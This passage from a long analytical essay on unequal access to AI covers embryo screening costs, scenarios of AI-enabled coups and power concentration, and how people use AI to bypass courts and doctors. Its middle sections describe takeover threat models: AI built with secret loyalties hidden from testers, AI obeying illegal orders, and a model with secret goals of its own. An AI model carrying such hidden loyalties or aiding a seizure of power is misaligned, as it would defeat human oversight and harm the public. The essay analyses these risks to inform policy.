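Customers haven't necessarily benefited from falling costs, however. Gwern estimated in *Embryo selection* (2016) that screening added about $1,500 to the cost of IVF, plus $200 per embryo, and expected the cost of sequencing to drop rapidly. For five embryos, that comes to $2,500, a fifth of what Orchid charges a decade later. Orchid's test is more thorough because it reads almost the whole genome, and Gwern was estimating costs, not retail prices. Even so, a company with few competitors can keep much of the saving.

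Price could affect access to particular traits. Commenters on the guide say that Herasight's standard product costs $50,000 and that a version for about $20,000 leaves out IQ. One of them objects that including IQ would probably cost the company nothing extra, but admits to not knowing its finances.

A low price might not make embryo screening common, because screening requires IVF. IVF is physically gruelling and carries risks, and most couples can conceive without it. Preventive's founder has estimated that editing an embryo would cost only about $5,000, but parents would still need IVF, and someone would first have to pay for years of safety research.

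### When an advantage depends on others lacking it

Some advantages are useful in themselves. If screening prevents a child from developing heart disease, the child benefits just as much when every other child is healthy too. Other advantages, which economists call positional goods, are useful only because most people lack them. Being taller than average helps a basketball player get picked, but if everyone grew by the same amount, nobody's chances would change.

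Higher intelligence may help a child understand more and later do more for other people, but it also helps the child compete for a limited number of places. Suppose a university admits the top 2% by IQ, and screening raises one child's expected IQ by 6 points. The child's chance of admission rises from 2% to about 5%. If every child gains 6 points, the cut-off also rises by 6 points, and the child's chance returns to 2%.

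Delayed access to embryo screening matters for both health and positional advantages, because parents can't use it for a child who has already been born. A family that buys its first phone ten years late catches up immediately, but a child born during a ten-year wait for screening misses the benefit for life. Later families still get the full benefit of a health advantage once the price falls. When the advantage is positional, early buyers gain at other people's expense, and later buyers pay only to get back to where they started.

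The lead may also continue after the price falls. One commenter suggests that Herasight could put its newest IQ predictor in its expensive product and an older one in the cheaper version. Last year's score would still provide most of the benefit for preventing disease, but people seeking a competitive advantage would be behind those who had the newest score.

TsviBT argues that a delay is still not very harmful, because genetic gains build up over generations while technology improves in years. Inheritance partly supports this, because a child gets half of each parent's genes. If someone with a 6-point genetic gain has children with an unscreened partner, the children inherit 3 points of it on average, and the grandchildren 1.5. The advantage would last longer if screened people mostly married each other, or if their families bought screening again in each generation. But the argument assumes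 that the price of screening will fall within a generation, and the price of IVF in the United States hasn't. Even if it does fall, unscreened children would have to compete with screened classmates in the meantime.

### Bans and the people who can travel

The case for a ban is strongest for positional advantages, which disappear once everyone has them. If every family would buy such an advantage, a ban saves them the money and the medical risk, and could also spare parents the pressure to keep up. Katie Hasson, who directs the Center for Genetics and Society, fears an attempt to produce "a superior form of humanity".

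That reasoning doesn't justify denying parents a way to prevent serious disease. British law tries to separate preventing disease from selecting for traits like IQ by allowing embryo screening only for serious inherited diseases, according to Progress Educational Trust's *Genetic screening of embryos may not lead to smarter babies*. The distinction is hard to enforce because the same DNA data can produce both a disease score and an IQ score, and a company abroad can calculate the IQ score from the data alone.

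Opponents of bans argue that rich people will go elsewhere, as some cancer patients already do. In the interview *‘There is no way to stop this’* (Kleeman, 2026), Tie, who used to be married to He Jiankui, says that embryo editing can't be stopped, but she has a commercial interest in people believing it. A ban can also keep the price high by shutting out the competitors and insurers who might have made the procedure affordable. If parents return home with an edited child, their own country can't undo the change, and its doctors may never learn what to watch for.

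The bans on editing seem to have held so far, with only one publicly known case in eight years. But parents also have good reason to avoid a procedure that nobody has shown to be safe, so this record is weak evidence of what would happen if it worked. If a clinic abroad proved that editing was safe, many more parents would want it, and a ban at home would mainly stop those who couldn't afford the trip.

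## How exclusive capability could become political or economic power

Embryo screening might give a child an advantage over classmates, but it doesn't give the parents power over other people. Ruling requires the cooperation of many people. Even a dictator depends on soldiers to use force, officials to carry out decisions and workers to produce the wealth that pays for both. Any of them might refuse, but if AI did their jobs, the dictator would no longer need their cooperation.

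Seizing power can take very few people. In Dahomey, now Benin, 60 soldiers deposed the president in 1967, and ten carried out a coup in Ghana in 1981, according to 80,000 Hours. Tom Davidson, an AI strategy researcher, explains how in AXRP's podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, drawing on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. Soldiers don't want to fight one another, so most side with whoever they expect to win. Plotters therefore capture a radio station and announce that the army supports them. If nobody objects, the announcement starts to look true, even if most soldiers preferred the old government.

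Staying in power takes many more people than seizing it. After one coup in Ghana, discontent spread so widely that the soldiers handed power back to a more democratic government. They might have kept power if machines could have replaced the people who stopped cooperating.

Established democracies rarely have military coups, because their soldiers are loyal to the constitution and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. An elected leader can gradually remove the limits on their own power, as happened in Venezuela, but only if judges, legislators and officials cooperate.

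### Three risk factors

Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar set out how AI could change this in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Forethought is a research institute, and the report considers AI that surpasses top human experts in skills such as strategy, hacking and weapons development. That was far beyond anything in existence when they published it in April 2025. They describe three risk factors:

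- Singular loyalty: AI systems that replace soldiers or officials could openly obey one leader, even when people would have refused.
- Secret loyalty: AI systems could appear to serve an institution while working for someone else, such as the head of the company that built them.
- Exclusive access: a few people could have much better AI than everyone else for planning, persuasion, hacking or designing weapons.

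Loyal AI systems are dangerous only if governments or armies give them important jobs, but exclusive access to advanced AI could matter before then. In The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, Davidson imagines senior people at the leading AI project diverting 1% of its computing power to working out how to gain power. Outsiders might not notice, because all the work would happen on a server.

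Access could narrow because fewer projects can compete. Training costs are rising, and the first project to automate AI research might pull far ahead. A government might also merge several projects into one for security reasons, which could create a lead of many years. The leading project would probably withhold its most dangerous capabilities from the public and release the others late.

Access could narrow within a project too, partly because of safety rules. A company may decide that most of its employees shouldn't use a model's hacking or weapons skills, but its chief executive could demand an exemption, perhaps by arguing that monitoring slows work. Officials could make similar demands in the name of national security. Researchers currently need the best models to do their jobs, but if AI takes over the research, only the most senior people may still have access. Those people could also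 hide how good the models are, because no rule at the time required companies to disclose what their internal models could do.

Part of this has since happened with the restricted releases of 2026, but there is no public evidence that any executive has had sole access to a powerful model.

### From private access to control

One of Forethought's scenarios begins with a company whose AI takes over its AI research and ends with its chief executive ruling the country. The table lists what would have to go right for the chief executive at each stage.

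| Stage | What would have to go right |
|---|---|
| AI takes over the research, and progress accelerates | The company doesn't run short of chips, and no rival reaches the same point soon afterwards |
| AI replaces the company's employees | The systems work reliably without supervision, and no departing employee raises an effective alarm |
| The company raises trillions of dollars | Customers and investors prefer it to every rival, and governments let it keep the money |
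| It builds factories and a robot workforce | It gets land, energy, materials and permits quickly, and the robots can do the physical work |
| The government tries to break it up, and the chief executive orders the robots to make weapons | Officials have waited too long, nobody discovers the plan, and the AI obeys an illegal order |
| The chief executive takes power | The army can't or won't respond, and the rest of the country complies |

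The chief executive's plan fails if opponents stop any one stage. In this story the government acts only after the company has its factories. In June 2026 the US government stepped in within days of Anthropic's release, over a much smaller concern. A company on this path would have to conceal its progress or make the government reluctant to intervene. Davidson suggests it could point to the wealth it was creating, threaten to move abroad, or form an alliance with the head of state.

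### How profit could extend a lead

A company with the best AI could also gain power more slowly and without weapons, by earning more than its rivals, spending the money on computing power, and using that to build still better AI.

Whether reinvestment widens the lead depends on each company's return on its spending. Suppose a leader has twice its rival's computing budget and both reinvest everything. If both earn 40% a year, the leader's budget is still twice its rival's after five years. If the leader earns 100% a year because customers pay extra for the best model, while the rival earns 40%, the leader's budget is about 12 times its rival's after five years.

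The loop therefore works only if the leader keeps earning unusually high returns. Two companies with similar models have to compete on price, which passes much of the benefit to their customers. Investors can also fund a rival through several poor years if they expect it to catch up.

Human workers receive about half of world GDP, roughly $50 trillion a year. Davidson argues that a company with sole control of AI that could do all intellectual work might collect a double-digit percentage of world GDP. It could outbid everyone else for chips, since the world produced less than a trillion dollars' worth a year when he spoke in 2025, and then buy land, machinery and raw materials. He calls the economics "surprisingly plausible", but thinks it "a bit of a stretch" that other powerful people would let it happen.

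Davidson thinks a country could outgrow the rest of the world more easily than a company could. The United States already produces a quarter of world GDP and might pass half if it kept control of the best AI, while no company is anywhere near half. According to 80,000 Hours, an actor that wanted to go further would have to start with more than half of world GDP, give up some of the gains from trade and stop its technology from spreading. It would also have to accept that one of its own factions might later copy the strategy.

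### Whether money will matter more

Another argument is that owning capital, such as money, factories and computers, will bring more power once AI can do most work. At present, money doesn't reliably buy talent, because very able people are rare, hard to recognise and often care about more than pay. Jeff Bezos had far more money than Elon Musk and founded Blue Origin two years before Musk founded SpaceX, but SpaceX came to dominate the rocket industry.

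In a December 2025 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, Hadshar adds that organisations become inefficient beyond a certain size, and that an economy can't quickly produce more people. AI workers would be easier to coordinate, and their owner could copy them as fast as computing power allowed. She therefore expects a much faster feedback loop between wealth and power.

This would help owners at the expense of workers, but it wouldn't necessarily put one owner in charge. If thousands of companies and investors can hire the same AI workers, they can still compete. Society might become very unequal and still have many powerful people. One company could dominate only if the others couldn't buy similar AI or enough computers to run it.

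Wealth could also bring political power without a coup. Governments have an economic reason to look after their citizens, because healthy, educated workers pay more tax. 80,000 Hours argues that this reason would disappear if a few AI companies paid most of the tax instead.

Hadshar describes a possible future in the United States where elections continue, but political parties choose their candidates with the help of AI systems biased towards the big technology companies that run them. Nobody has a job, so voters elect whoever offers the best state benefits, while a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment. This comes close to 80,000 Hours' definition of extreme power concentration, in which a small number of people make all the important decisions about the future.

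Many experts already worry about a milder version, in which AI companies gain power over the governments meant to oversee them. This was one of the top concerns among about 350 experts surveyed by the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR). In June 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other companies joined world leaders at the G7 summit to discuss AI governance, a form of influence that falls far short of control.

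The least developed part of the argument is how AI might stop people from understanding what is happening and organising against it. Hadshar, who wrote the 80,000 Hours profile, says in *New 80k problem profile* that she found surprisingly little analysis of this, though she thinks it might be very important.

### How large a lead would have to be

Whether a lead in AI is dangerous depends on how much AI improves during that lead and whether the leader can use the improvement before rivals catch up, so no particular number of months makes a lead dangerous.

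Davidson worries most that AI will speed up AI research. If research ran ten times as fast as usual, a company three months ahead would be ahead by 30 months of ordinary progress. A rival that sped up equally three months later would stay 30 months behind for as long as the fast progress lasted. Three months after the leader returned to its normal pace, the gap would be back to three months of ordinary progress, so the leader would have to turn its advantage into something lasting before then.

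Open-weight models trail the best public closed models by a few months. At an ordinary pace of progress, that is enough time to find many software flaws but probably not enough to build an industrial empire. The leading companies are often only weeks apart, and there is no clear evidence that AI has sped up research tenfold. A company's unreleased models could be further ahead, but the separate cryptographic discoveries by Anthropic and OpenAI suggest that those two companies are fairly close, at least in cryptography.

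A short lag gives much less protection against a head of state than against a company. In The Cognitive Revolution, Davidson points out that a government could make its army's AI systems loyal to the president even if a hundred companies sold equally good models. Open-weight models wouldn't remove this danger, because it would come from the president's control of the army.

### Factories, soldiers and courts

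AI can design a factory in an afternoon, but building it can take years. A few months' lead in software therefore helps little unless robots speed up construction too. The leaders in AI aren't necessarily the leaders in robotics, where Davidson thought in 2025 that China was well ahead of the United States.

It is even harder for a company to gain control of soldiers. Arms manufacturers already supply armies, but Davidson told AXRP he knew of none that had used its weapons to stage a coup itself. He said this is because trained soldiers have to operate the weapons and armies buy from several suppliers. If one company's AI designed a fully autonomous army, neither obstacle would remain.

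Even so, such an army would probably use hundreds of specialised AI systems in different kinds of equipment. The company would have to build hidden control into enough of them without alerting military experts, who already look for foreign sabotage. Davidson accepts that this might be impossible.

Someone with a big enough advantage in hacking might try to take over a military's existing systems. That could give them control of a country only if machines had already replaced many of its soldiers. According to 80,000 Hours, forecasters on the website Metaculus gave a 30% chance that at least one G20 country would field a fully autonomous lethal weapon by 2030, though fielding one such weapon is very different from automating an army.

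A better model might find a loophole or write a persuasive argument, but it wouldn't give its owner the legal authority of a judge or a minister. A court would still have to accept the argument, and officials would have to act on the ruling.

A US president starts with much more authority, including command of the armed forces. Davidson thinks the Constitution is clearly meant to limit that command, but he isn't confident that its text would forbid a robot army that simply obeyed the president. Human soldiers can refuse an illegal order, but robots might carry it out unless someone had designed them to refuse.

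Davidson considers it "a lot less clear" that exclusive access alone would be enough for a coup. He thinks a leader would most likely use it to get advice on how to put loyal AI systems into the government and the army. The leader would still need other people to accept those systems.

### Whether rivals and insiders would respond

Almost everyone would have reason to resist a takeover by a tiny group, but Hadshar says they might not notice in time or manage to work together. She doubts that everyone would suddenly become sensible, because that hasn't happened before.

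Rival companies could respond more effectively than the public. If two companies had similarly capable AI, each could check the other's systems for hidden loyalties, and an army could buy from both. Davidson thinks having even two separate companies would greatly reduce the risk. That protection would disappear if they merged or the government combined them.

Insiders can also stop a plot, because a chief executive can't tell hundreds of employees about a planned coup and expect them all to keep quiet. The people who train a company's models and test them for hidden behaviour would be especially hard to leave out of the plot. If AI did their work, the chief executive would need fewer accomplices. At the end of 2026, both Anthropic and OpenAI still had many human researchers, and insiders at both had told Axios about their concerns over unreleased models.

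A chief executive might also fear that the AI would betray them. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Davidson for AXRP, argued that anyone who can build an AI with a secret loyalty should worry that it has secret goals of its own. Even a 5% chance of this might deter someone who already has a comfortable life. Davidson agreed that the fear might stop a company from rushing its AI into the army. But he expects companies to deploy their systems widely despite such doubts, in which case adding a secret loyalty might not seem much riskier.

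### Davidson's estimate

In July 2025 Davidson guessed that the United States had about a 10% chance of an AI-enabled coup in the next 30 years, and about a 2% chance of a coup if AI were left out. He told AXRP that his 10% figure was "very made up".

Davidson thinks some of the conditions for an AI-enabled coup are likely. He expects that only a few companies will develop the most powerful AI, that their leaders will face few effective checks, and that many of those leaders will want a little more influence. As an example, he says that Musk altered the chatbot Grok's instructions so that it promoted political views Musk liked. Davidson thinks it less likely that a company leader would do something truly outrageous, or that it would succeed. As a rough illustration, he gives these two steps a 40% chance each, or 16% combined, which he treats as being in the same range as 10%. He adds that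 the total might be higher, because either a company or a president could carry out a coup.

The answer depends heavily on how many stages one counts. If each of the six stages in the table above had a 70% chance of success once the previous one had succeeded, the chief executive would complete all six about 12% of the time. At 50% each, the chance would be under 2%.

Davidson based the 30-year figure on three expectations: that AI would keep improving quickly, that the United States would do little to regulate AI companies, and that it would struggle to constrain its president. The second expectation now looks partly out of date, since the government spent much of 2026 intervening in the release of new models. These interventions make it harder for a company to act unnoticed, but they also give the executive branch more say over who can use the best AI. They may therefore have shifted the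 risk from companies to officials without reducing the total much.

He gave no figure for the next five years. He thought a coup that soon was possible only because AI might automate AI research within about three years.

His 10% is also not an estimate of the chance of extreme power concentration. 80,000 Hours notes that seizing one government could be a long way from making all the important decisions about the future. It gives no probability for extreme concentration but considers the chance high enough to be very concerning.

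### What the restriction of Mythos adds

Claude Mythos Preview provided a real case to compare with the theory. *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos*, a spring 2026 essay, argues that such models make some kinds of coup more plausible because a smaller group could disrupt important computer systems at a decisive moment. The essay supports Project Glasswing as a way to help defenders prepare, but objects that a private company was deciding whose systems deserved protection.

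A commenter on the essay argues that the advantage grows the longer the model stays private, giving other people more reason to pressure or infiltrate the company. The commenter sees only three possible outcomes: someone who holds or wants political power gains control of the model, the company seeks power itself, or the model stops being unique.

But temporarily restricting a model can also make a coup harder. Forethought itself recommends using powerful hacking AI to strengthen the defences of governments, AI companies and essential services before releasing it widely, with several people monitoring its use. Glasswing resembled this approach. Other companies developed models with similar abilities within months. Mythos was exceptional mainly at hacking, while the scenarios in Forethought's report involve AI that surpasses top experts at many things, often combined with automated armies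 that don't yet exist.

The events of June are even stronger evidence that Mythos did not give Anthropic political power. The company had perhaps the best hacking model in the world, and it still switched off its models when the government ordered it to. The commenter's first and third endings partly came true, because officials took control of access for a time and rivals caught up.

The same events make the argument about officials more convincing. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) accepts that temporarily restricting Mythos may have been right, but warns that restricted releases and export controls can concentrate power in a few companies and government agencies. It also points out that the administration's policy change followed a public clash over the military use of Claude, so officials might use safety measures to punish companies that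 displease them, though nobody has shown that this was the motive in June.

### Company leaders, officials and wealthy outsiders

The argument fits heads of state and other senior officials best, because they already have legal authority and command armed personnel. A president can openly demand AI systems that follow presidential orders, claim a legal right to them and dismiss officials who object. This doesn't require exclusive access, because ordinary commercial models might be enough once they can do the work. Davidson thinks the danger is greatest in countries such as China and Russia, where rulers already face few checks.

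Company leaders are likely to get the strongest AI first, but they have no army and no authority to govern. They would also have to keep any loyalties built into the AI secret for a long time. Davidson gives the example of someone developing a test five years later that reveals the loyalty in a stored copy of an old model. Lobbying, economic influence or an alliance with a head of state seems more realistic for them than a coup of their own.

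The argument is weakest for wealthy people outside AI companies. Forethought names the leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the biggest risks, and rich individuals aren't on that list. A billionaire with no role at an AI company generally has to use the same models as other customers, and can't order a company to hand over an unreleased one. Cheap AI labour would let the billionaire do more with the same money, but it would do the same for every other rich person. Billionaires can already fund politicians and buy shares in AI companies, and those are more plausible ways to gain power than arranging a private cancer treatment or running a small laboratory.

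## Why most people would still depend on institutions

Everyone, including billionaires, still needs institutions for things that expertise can't supply. For example, a tenant can use a model to find out that her landlord owes her money, but she still needs a court to make him pay.

### What institutions provide besides expertise

| What the institution provides | What a person with strong AI could do alone | What would still be missing |
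|---|---|---|
| Evidence from many cases | Read the published studies and analyse their own data | Other people's records, and a comparison group |
| Pooled risk | Estimate their own chance of a costly illness | Other people's premiums |
| Liability | Choose more carefully, and document what went wrong | Someone who has to compensate them |
| Enforceable decisions | Write a strong claim or propose a fair settlement | The power to make the other side comply |
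| Physical facilities | Find them, compare them and plan the work | The operating theatre and its staff |
| Trust between strangers | Check documents and reputations quickly | A record that the other side will accept |

A single patient can't find out how often a treatment or a tool fails. Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute gives the example of a program that the software company Epic sold to hospitals to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The program had seemed accurate in Epic's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in use. Researchers at the University of Michigan discovered this by comparing its predictions with the records of nearly 28,000 patients. A patient whose sepsis it missed could not have known whether the program was unreliable or had made a rare mistake. An AI company could gather similar evidence from millions of users,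 but it would then be an institution that those users depended on.

Pooling risk depends mostly on having many members. Suppose one person in a thousand needs a $500,000 treatment each year. In a fund with 100,000 members, about 100 people will need it, so each member pays about $500. A better AI model doesn't help someone outside the fund find $500,000, whereas a very rich person can just pay. AI could even make pooling harder. If half the members learned from it that they had almost no risk and left, the remaining members would each pay about $1,000 to treat the same 100 patients.

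If a hospital injures a patient, the patient can claim compensation from it, but someone who makes a drug at home on an AI model's advice may have nobody to sue. Rich people and companies often settle disputes through private arbitration, but if the loser refuses to pay, the winner still has to ask a court to enforce the decision.

People also rely on institutions to vouch for strangers. A pharmacist gives a controlled drug to someone she has never met because a licensed doctor prescribed it, and a bank lends against a house because a public register shows who owns it. An AI agent can check such records faster than a clerk, but AI also makes convincing forgeries easier to make, so a register that private individuals can't alter may become more valuable.

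AI mainly replaces advice. Money can replace insurance and pay for many facilities, as it did for Sijbrandij, but neither money nor AI gives anyone the legal power to bind other people without their consent.

### Whether institutions set the pace

Kapoor and colleagues sort opinions about AI by whether people take its power to transform society seriously and whether they take the obstacles to that transformation seriously. Many heads of AI companies, and some of the industry's strongest critics, take only its power seriously and expect superintelligence to overcome the obstacles. Other people treat existing professions, organisations and rules as fixed and want the technology to fit around them.

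Kapoor and colleagues reject both positions. While human and organisational change sets the pace, they value institutions as a source of stability, but they don't defend everything institutions do. They criticise resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers, and bans on legal advice from AI. They also ask what prevents researchers from doing more drug testing by computer simulation.

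The argument is strongest where a result has to pass through several stages. Suppose discovering a drug takes four years, and trials, approval and getting it into hospitals take another eight. If AI made discovery instant, patients would still wait eight years. To shorten that wait, someone has to change how trials and approvals work.

Institutions are also starting to use AI. US federal health agencies are testing it in care that doctors usually provide, according to KFF's *AI in Health Care Moves Toward More Autonomous Roles* (2026). If the tests succeed, a patient might see fewer doctors but still depend on a health system to provide the AI, prescribe the drugs and accept responsibility for mistakes.

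The best reply to Kapoor and colleagues is that an obstacle that slows an institution doesn't necessarily slow the people who go around it. They could be right about how fast society changes while a few people move much faster. Someone who expects superintelligence would add that AI might do much of the work that makes institutions slow, such as reviewing applications. They would also say that a system far beyond today's might find ways to bypass institutions that nobody has thought of. Kapoor and colleagues don't dismiss that possibility. They plan to test regularly how close AI is to automating AI research, and they want society to become more resilient instead of relying only on making the models safe.

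Ordinary people's use of AI partly supports both sides. Millions of people changed their habits within about three years, without waiting for hospitals or courts to adapt, but what they gained still depended heavily on those institutions.

### AI before and after the doctor

A Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 people in June 2026 found that 34% of American adults use chatbots for at least one of eight health-related reasons (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026, *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*). A quarter of adults use them to work out what is causing their symptoms. But 22% use them to learn more about a doctor's diagnosis and 20% to understand laboratory results, which they could hardly do without having seen a doctor or had a test. Only 15% use them to help decide whether to see a doctor.

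Other surveys also suggest that most people use AI alongside professionals. In an early 2026 poll by KFF, a health policy research organisation, 58% of those who had used AI for physical health advice later followed up with a doctor or other provider. For mental health advice, the figure was 42%. Texas 2036, a policy group, reports in its summary of the poll that 80% of all adults sought health information from a professional over the same period.

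Many people who use AI for health information use it to get more out of medical institutions. In a Gallup survey of more than 5,500 adults in late 2025, more than half of these users turned to AI before or after seeing a doctor, according to HealthDay's *One in Four Use AI for Health Information* (2026). Fox 5 NY's *AI shaping our health care decisions* reports that 46% said it made them more confident when talking to a professional or asking one questions.

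For a minority of people, AI does replace a doctor's visit. Among people in the Gallup survey who had used AI for health information in the past 30 days, 27% said they didn't want to pay for a visit and 14% said they couldn't. Fox 5 NY reports that 14% had skipped a visit because of what AI told them, though it is unclear whether that is 14% of all adults or of AI users. In a KFF (2026) poll, 19% named cost as a major reason for using AI, and 18% named the lack of a regular provider. Someone who asks a chatbot because she can't afford a doctor bypasses an institution out of need.

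In the KFF poll, 40% of uninsured people used AI for health information, compared with 31% of insured people. Yet Kikuchi and colleagues found that 48% of upper-income adults used chatbots for health, compared with 28% of lower-income adults. Age may explain part of this discrepancy, since young adults use AI more and are also more likely to be uninsured. People with good access to care may also use AI as an extra adviser, while others rely on it as their only one. NORC's *One Year Later, Use of AI for Health Information Jumps* reports slightly higher trust in AI among people without regular access to care, who have the fewest chances to check its advice with a professional.

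Much less is known about whether people's health improves. In the Pew survey, 95% of users called the information at least somewhat helpful, but a patient can find an answer helpful and still be wrong about her illness. *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (Bean et al., 2025) reports an experiment in which 1,298 people in Britain read descriptions of medical problems and decided what might be wrong. The models alone named a relevant condition about 95% of the time. People using the same models did so less than 35% of the time, no better than people who used their usual sources. Users often left out important details or overlooked the right answer. The models dated from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions, but a doctor can also examine a patient who doesn't know which details matter.

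### More lawsuits, few more victories

Law provides better evidence about outcomes because courts record how cases end. In *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, Shah and Levy (2026) examined about 4.6 million US federal civil cases, excluding those brought by prisoners. The share involving someone without a lawyer was about 11% for nearly two decades, but 16.8% in the 2025 fiscal year. The number of such cases rose from an average of about 23,000 a year to more than 41,000, while cases with lawyers on both sides stayed roughly constant. AI therefore doesn't seem to have replaced many lawyers in federal court. Most of the extra cases probably came from people who would not otherwise have sued.

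Shah and Levy explain the choice with a simple model. Someone with a claim hires a lawyer only if

lawyer's price ≤ extra payoff expected with a lawyer + value of the effort saved

AI makes it less work for people to represent themselves in court, mainly by making legal documents easier to write. This matters most in disputes where writing the complaint is a large part of the job. The share of people representing themselves rose sharply in areas such as civil rights and consumer credit, but barely changed in patent and securities cases, where a lawyer's skill adds much more to the expected payoff.

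Once a case is in court, the results look much as they did before.

| How self-represented cases ended, if within 180 days | Before AI | Since AI |
|---|---|---|
| A judge dismissed the case | About 60% | 63% |
| The parties settled | About 20% | 23% |
| The self-represented side lost | 19% | 13% |
| The self-represented side won | Under 1% | Under 1% |

Levy told MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success* that it is unclear whether people are getting more access to justice. But if filings rise and the percentages stay stable, more people still get something. Settlements within 180 days rose from roughly 390 a quarter to over 900. The court records don't show how much those people received, or whether the other side paid just to end a nuisance.

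In *The New Pro Se*, Cohen-Sasson (2026) compared complaints that looked AI-written with others from the same period. The study flagged complaints based on a combination of even sentence lengths, words that AI uses unusually often, and varied vocabulary. The flagged complaints cited more law, with a median of 6 citations per 1,000 words compared with 4.4 for the rest. Yet among cases that had ended, judges dismissed 61.1% of the flagged ones and 53.6% of the others. Neither group had a clear advantage in the few cases that reached a judgment. Cohen-Sasson distinguishes this access to drafting from the ability to win a useful result.

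This doesn't prove that AI made anyone's case worse. People with weak claims, whom a lawyer would have turned away, may be more likely to use a chatbot to write the complaint. Careful users who rewrite the draft may also escape detection. About 79% of the flagged complaints came from people who had not appeared earlier in the sample, compared with 70% of the others, so a few habitual litigants don't explain the pattern. The overall rise also doesn't come mainly from the poorest, since the share of self-represented plaintiffs who had their court fees waived fell from 42% to 36%.

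Researchers disagree about how much of the increase AI caused. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* points to growing household debt and to federal agencies that stopped bringing cases on people's behalf in 2025. Debt is a weak explanation for these figures, because people who fall behind on payments usually get sued, and nearly all the growth came from people suing someone else. Weaker enforcement fits better, since people would then have to sue for themselves. But it can't explain the whole rise, because the share had already reached 14.5% in the 2024 fiscal year, before the change of administration.

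Georgetown Law also distrusts software that claims to detect AI writing, and a November 2026 study of state courts supports that doubt. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses*, one detector flagged anywhere from 10% to 98% of the same complaints from Santa Clara County, California, depending on its settings. The Stanford researchers calibrated their own estimate with filings that cited invented cases, a strong sign of AI use. They found signs of AI in more than a third of the 2026 complaints they examined. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* notes that the study left out debt collection cases.

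Courts can't expand as quickly as people can write complaints. Congress sets the number of federal judges, and interim guidance forbids judges to draft opinions with AI. By the second quarter of 2025, self-represented cases were generating 158% more entries in each court's records during their first 180 days than before AI. Cases with lawyers also generated more entries each. Shah and Levy found that cases still took about as long as before. If the extra work eventually causes delays, people with strong claims will wait longer too.

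There is less evidence on how people use AI to deal with government offices. Cohen-Sasson found that in court appeals over Social Security benefits, the share of people without a lawyer fell by about two percentage points after ChatGPT appeared. Lawyers in these cases usually take their fee from the benefits they recover, so claimants have less reason to do without one. Some people may still use AI earlier, to fill in the original application or understand a refusal letter, but court records wouldn't show this.

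### What happens to those who stay

People can achieve only so much by bypassing an institution if they still rely on institutions for other things. A person who avoids a hospital for one treatment may need it for the next, and a company that replaces its staff with AI still needs courts to enforce its contracts. This dependence makes it harder to turn a private advantage into lasting power. But it doesn't help people who have no alternative to an institution, and they suffer most if its service gets worse.

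In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman explained why a service might get worse after some of its users leave. He distinguished two responses to a declining organisation. Exit means leaving, and voice means staying and trying to change it, for example by complaining or voting. Loyalty makes people slower to leave, which gives voice more time to work.

Hirschman's starting point was the Nigerian railway, which ran badly even though lorries competed with it for long-distance freight. The customers who cared most about delays were the first to switch to lorries, and the railway's managers were under little financial pressure to improve because they could count on public money to cover the losses. Hirschman thought the same could happen to public schools if the parents most concerned about quality moved their children to private ones.

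An invented example shows how a few people leaving an institution can have a large effect. A public clinic has 1,000 patients. A hundred of them are confident and well connected, and 15% of this group complain when appointments run late, compared with 1% of the other 900. The manager acts if at least 20 people complain.

| Situation | Complaints from the confident group | Complaints from the other 900 | Total |
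|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone stays | 15 | 9 | 24 |
| 60 confident patients leave | 6 | 9 | 15 |
| 60 leave, and AI helps the others complain | 6 | 18 | 24 |

When 60 confident patients leave for a private service, the clinic loses 6% of its patients but more than a third of its complaints, so the manager stops acting. The last row shows what would happen if AI doubled the share of other patients who complain, to 2%, by helping them write a clear letter and find out where to send it. The pressure on the manager would return to its original level.

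AI could therefore strengthen voice as well as exit, and the growth in lawsuits suggests that many people will use it that way. But the effect may not last. When a patient spent an evening writing a letter, it used to show that the problem mattered to him. A manager who receives hundreds of polished complaints, many of them trivial, may start to ignore them all.

### When leaving does no harm

Hirschman's argument depends on who leaves, how effectively they complained, and whether their departure hurts the institution. If a hospital loses money each time a patient leaves, it has a reason to improve even if nobody complains. If it is overcrowded, departures may shorten the queue for those who stay. Studies of private schooling have found different results.

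In 1981, Chile began paying for pupils to attend private schools, and the share of pupils in them grew by about 20 percentage points. *The effects of generalized school choice on achievement and stratification* (Hsieh and Urquiola, 2006) compared areas where private schools grew quickly with areas where they grew slowly. It found no improvement in average results, but the strongest pupils had tended to leave public schools. Hirschman feared this kind of sorting, although the study couldn't show that losing vocal parents made the public schools worse.

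*The Aggregate Effect of School Choice* (Muralidharan and Sundararaman, 2015) reports an experiment in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh in which a lottery gave some public school pupils vouchers for private schools. After four years, the pupils left behind did no worse than similar pupils in villages where nobody received a voucher. The researchers had chosen at random which villages would have the programme, so they could compare the two groups.

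Results were better still in Florida, where the state helped lower-income pupils pay for private schools. In *Effects of Maturing Private School Choice Programs on Public School Students*, Figlio, Hart and Karbownik (2023) followed the pupils who stayed in public schools. As the programme grew, those whose schools faced more private competition had better test scores and fewer absences and suspensions. Competition may have pushed the schools to improve.

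The programmes in India and Florida didn't mainly help the best-off families leave. If only rich patients can afford AI-assisted medicine, Chile may be the closer comparison. But rich patients who use AI for advice often still go to hospitals, and may complain more effectively than before. An institution is more likely to decline when influential people no longer need it at all, and few people have reached that point in medicine.

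### A bypass that anyone could use

Going around an institution can also improve the service for everyone. In *Institutional Bypasses* (2018), the legal scholars Mariana Mota Prado and Michael Trebilcock describe how this works. They define a bypass as a new route that people can choose while the old institution keeps running. Reformers often fail to change an office from inside because its staff resist, but a bypass leaves the office alone and competes with it.

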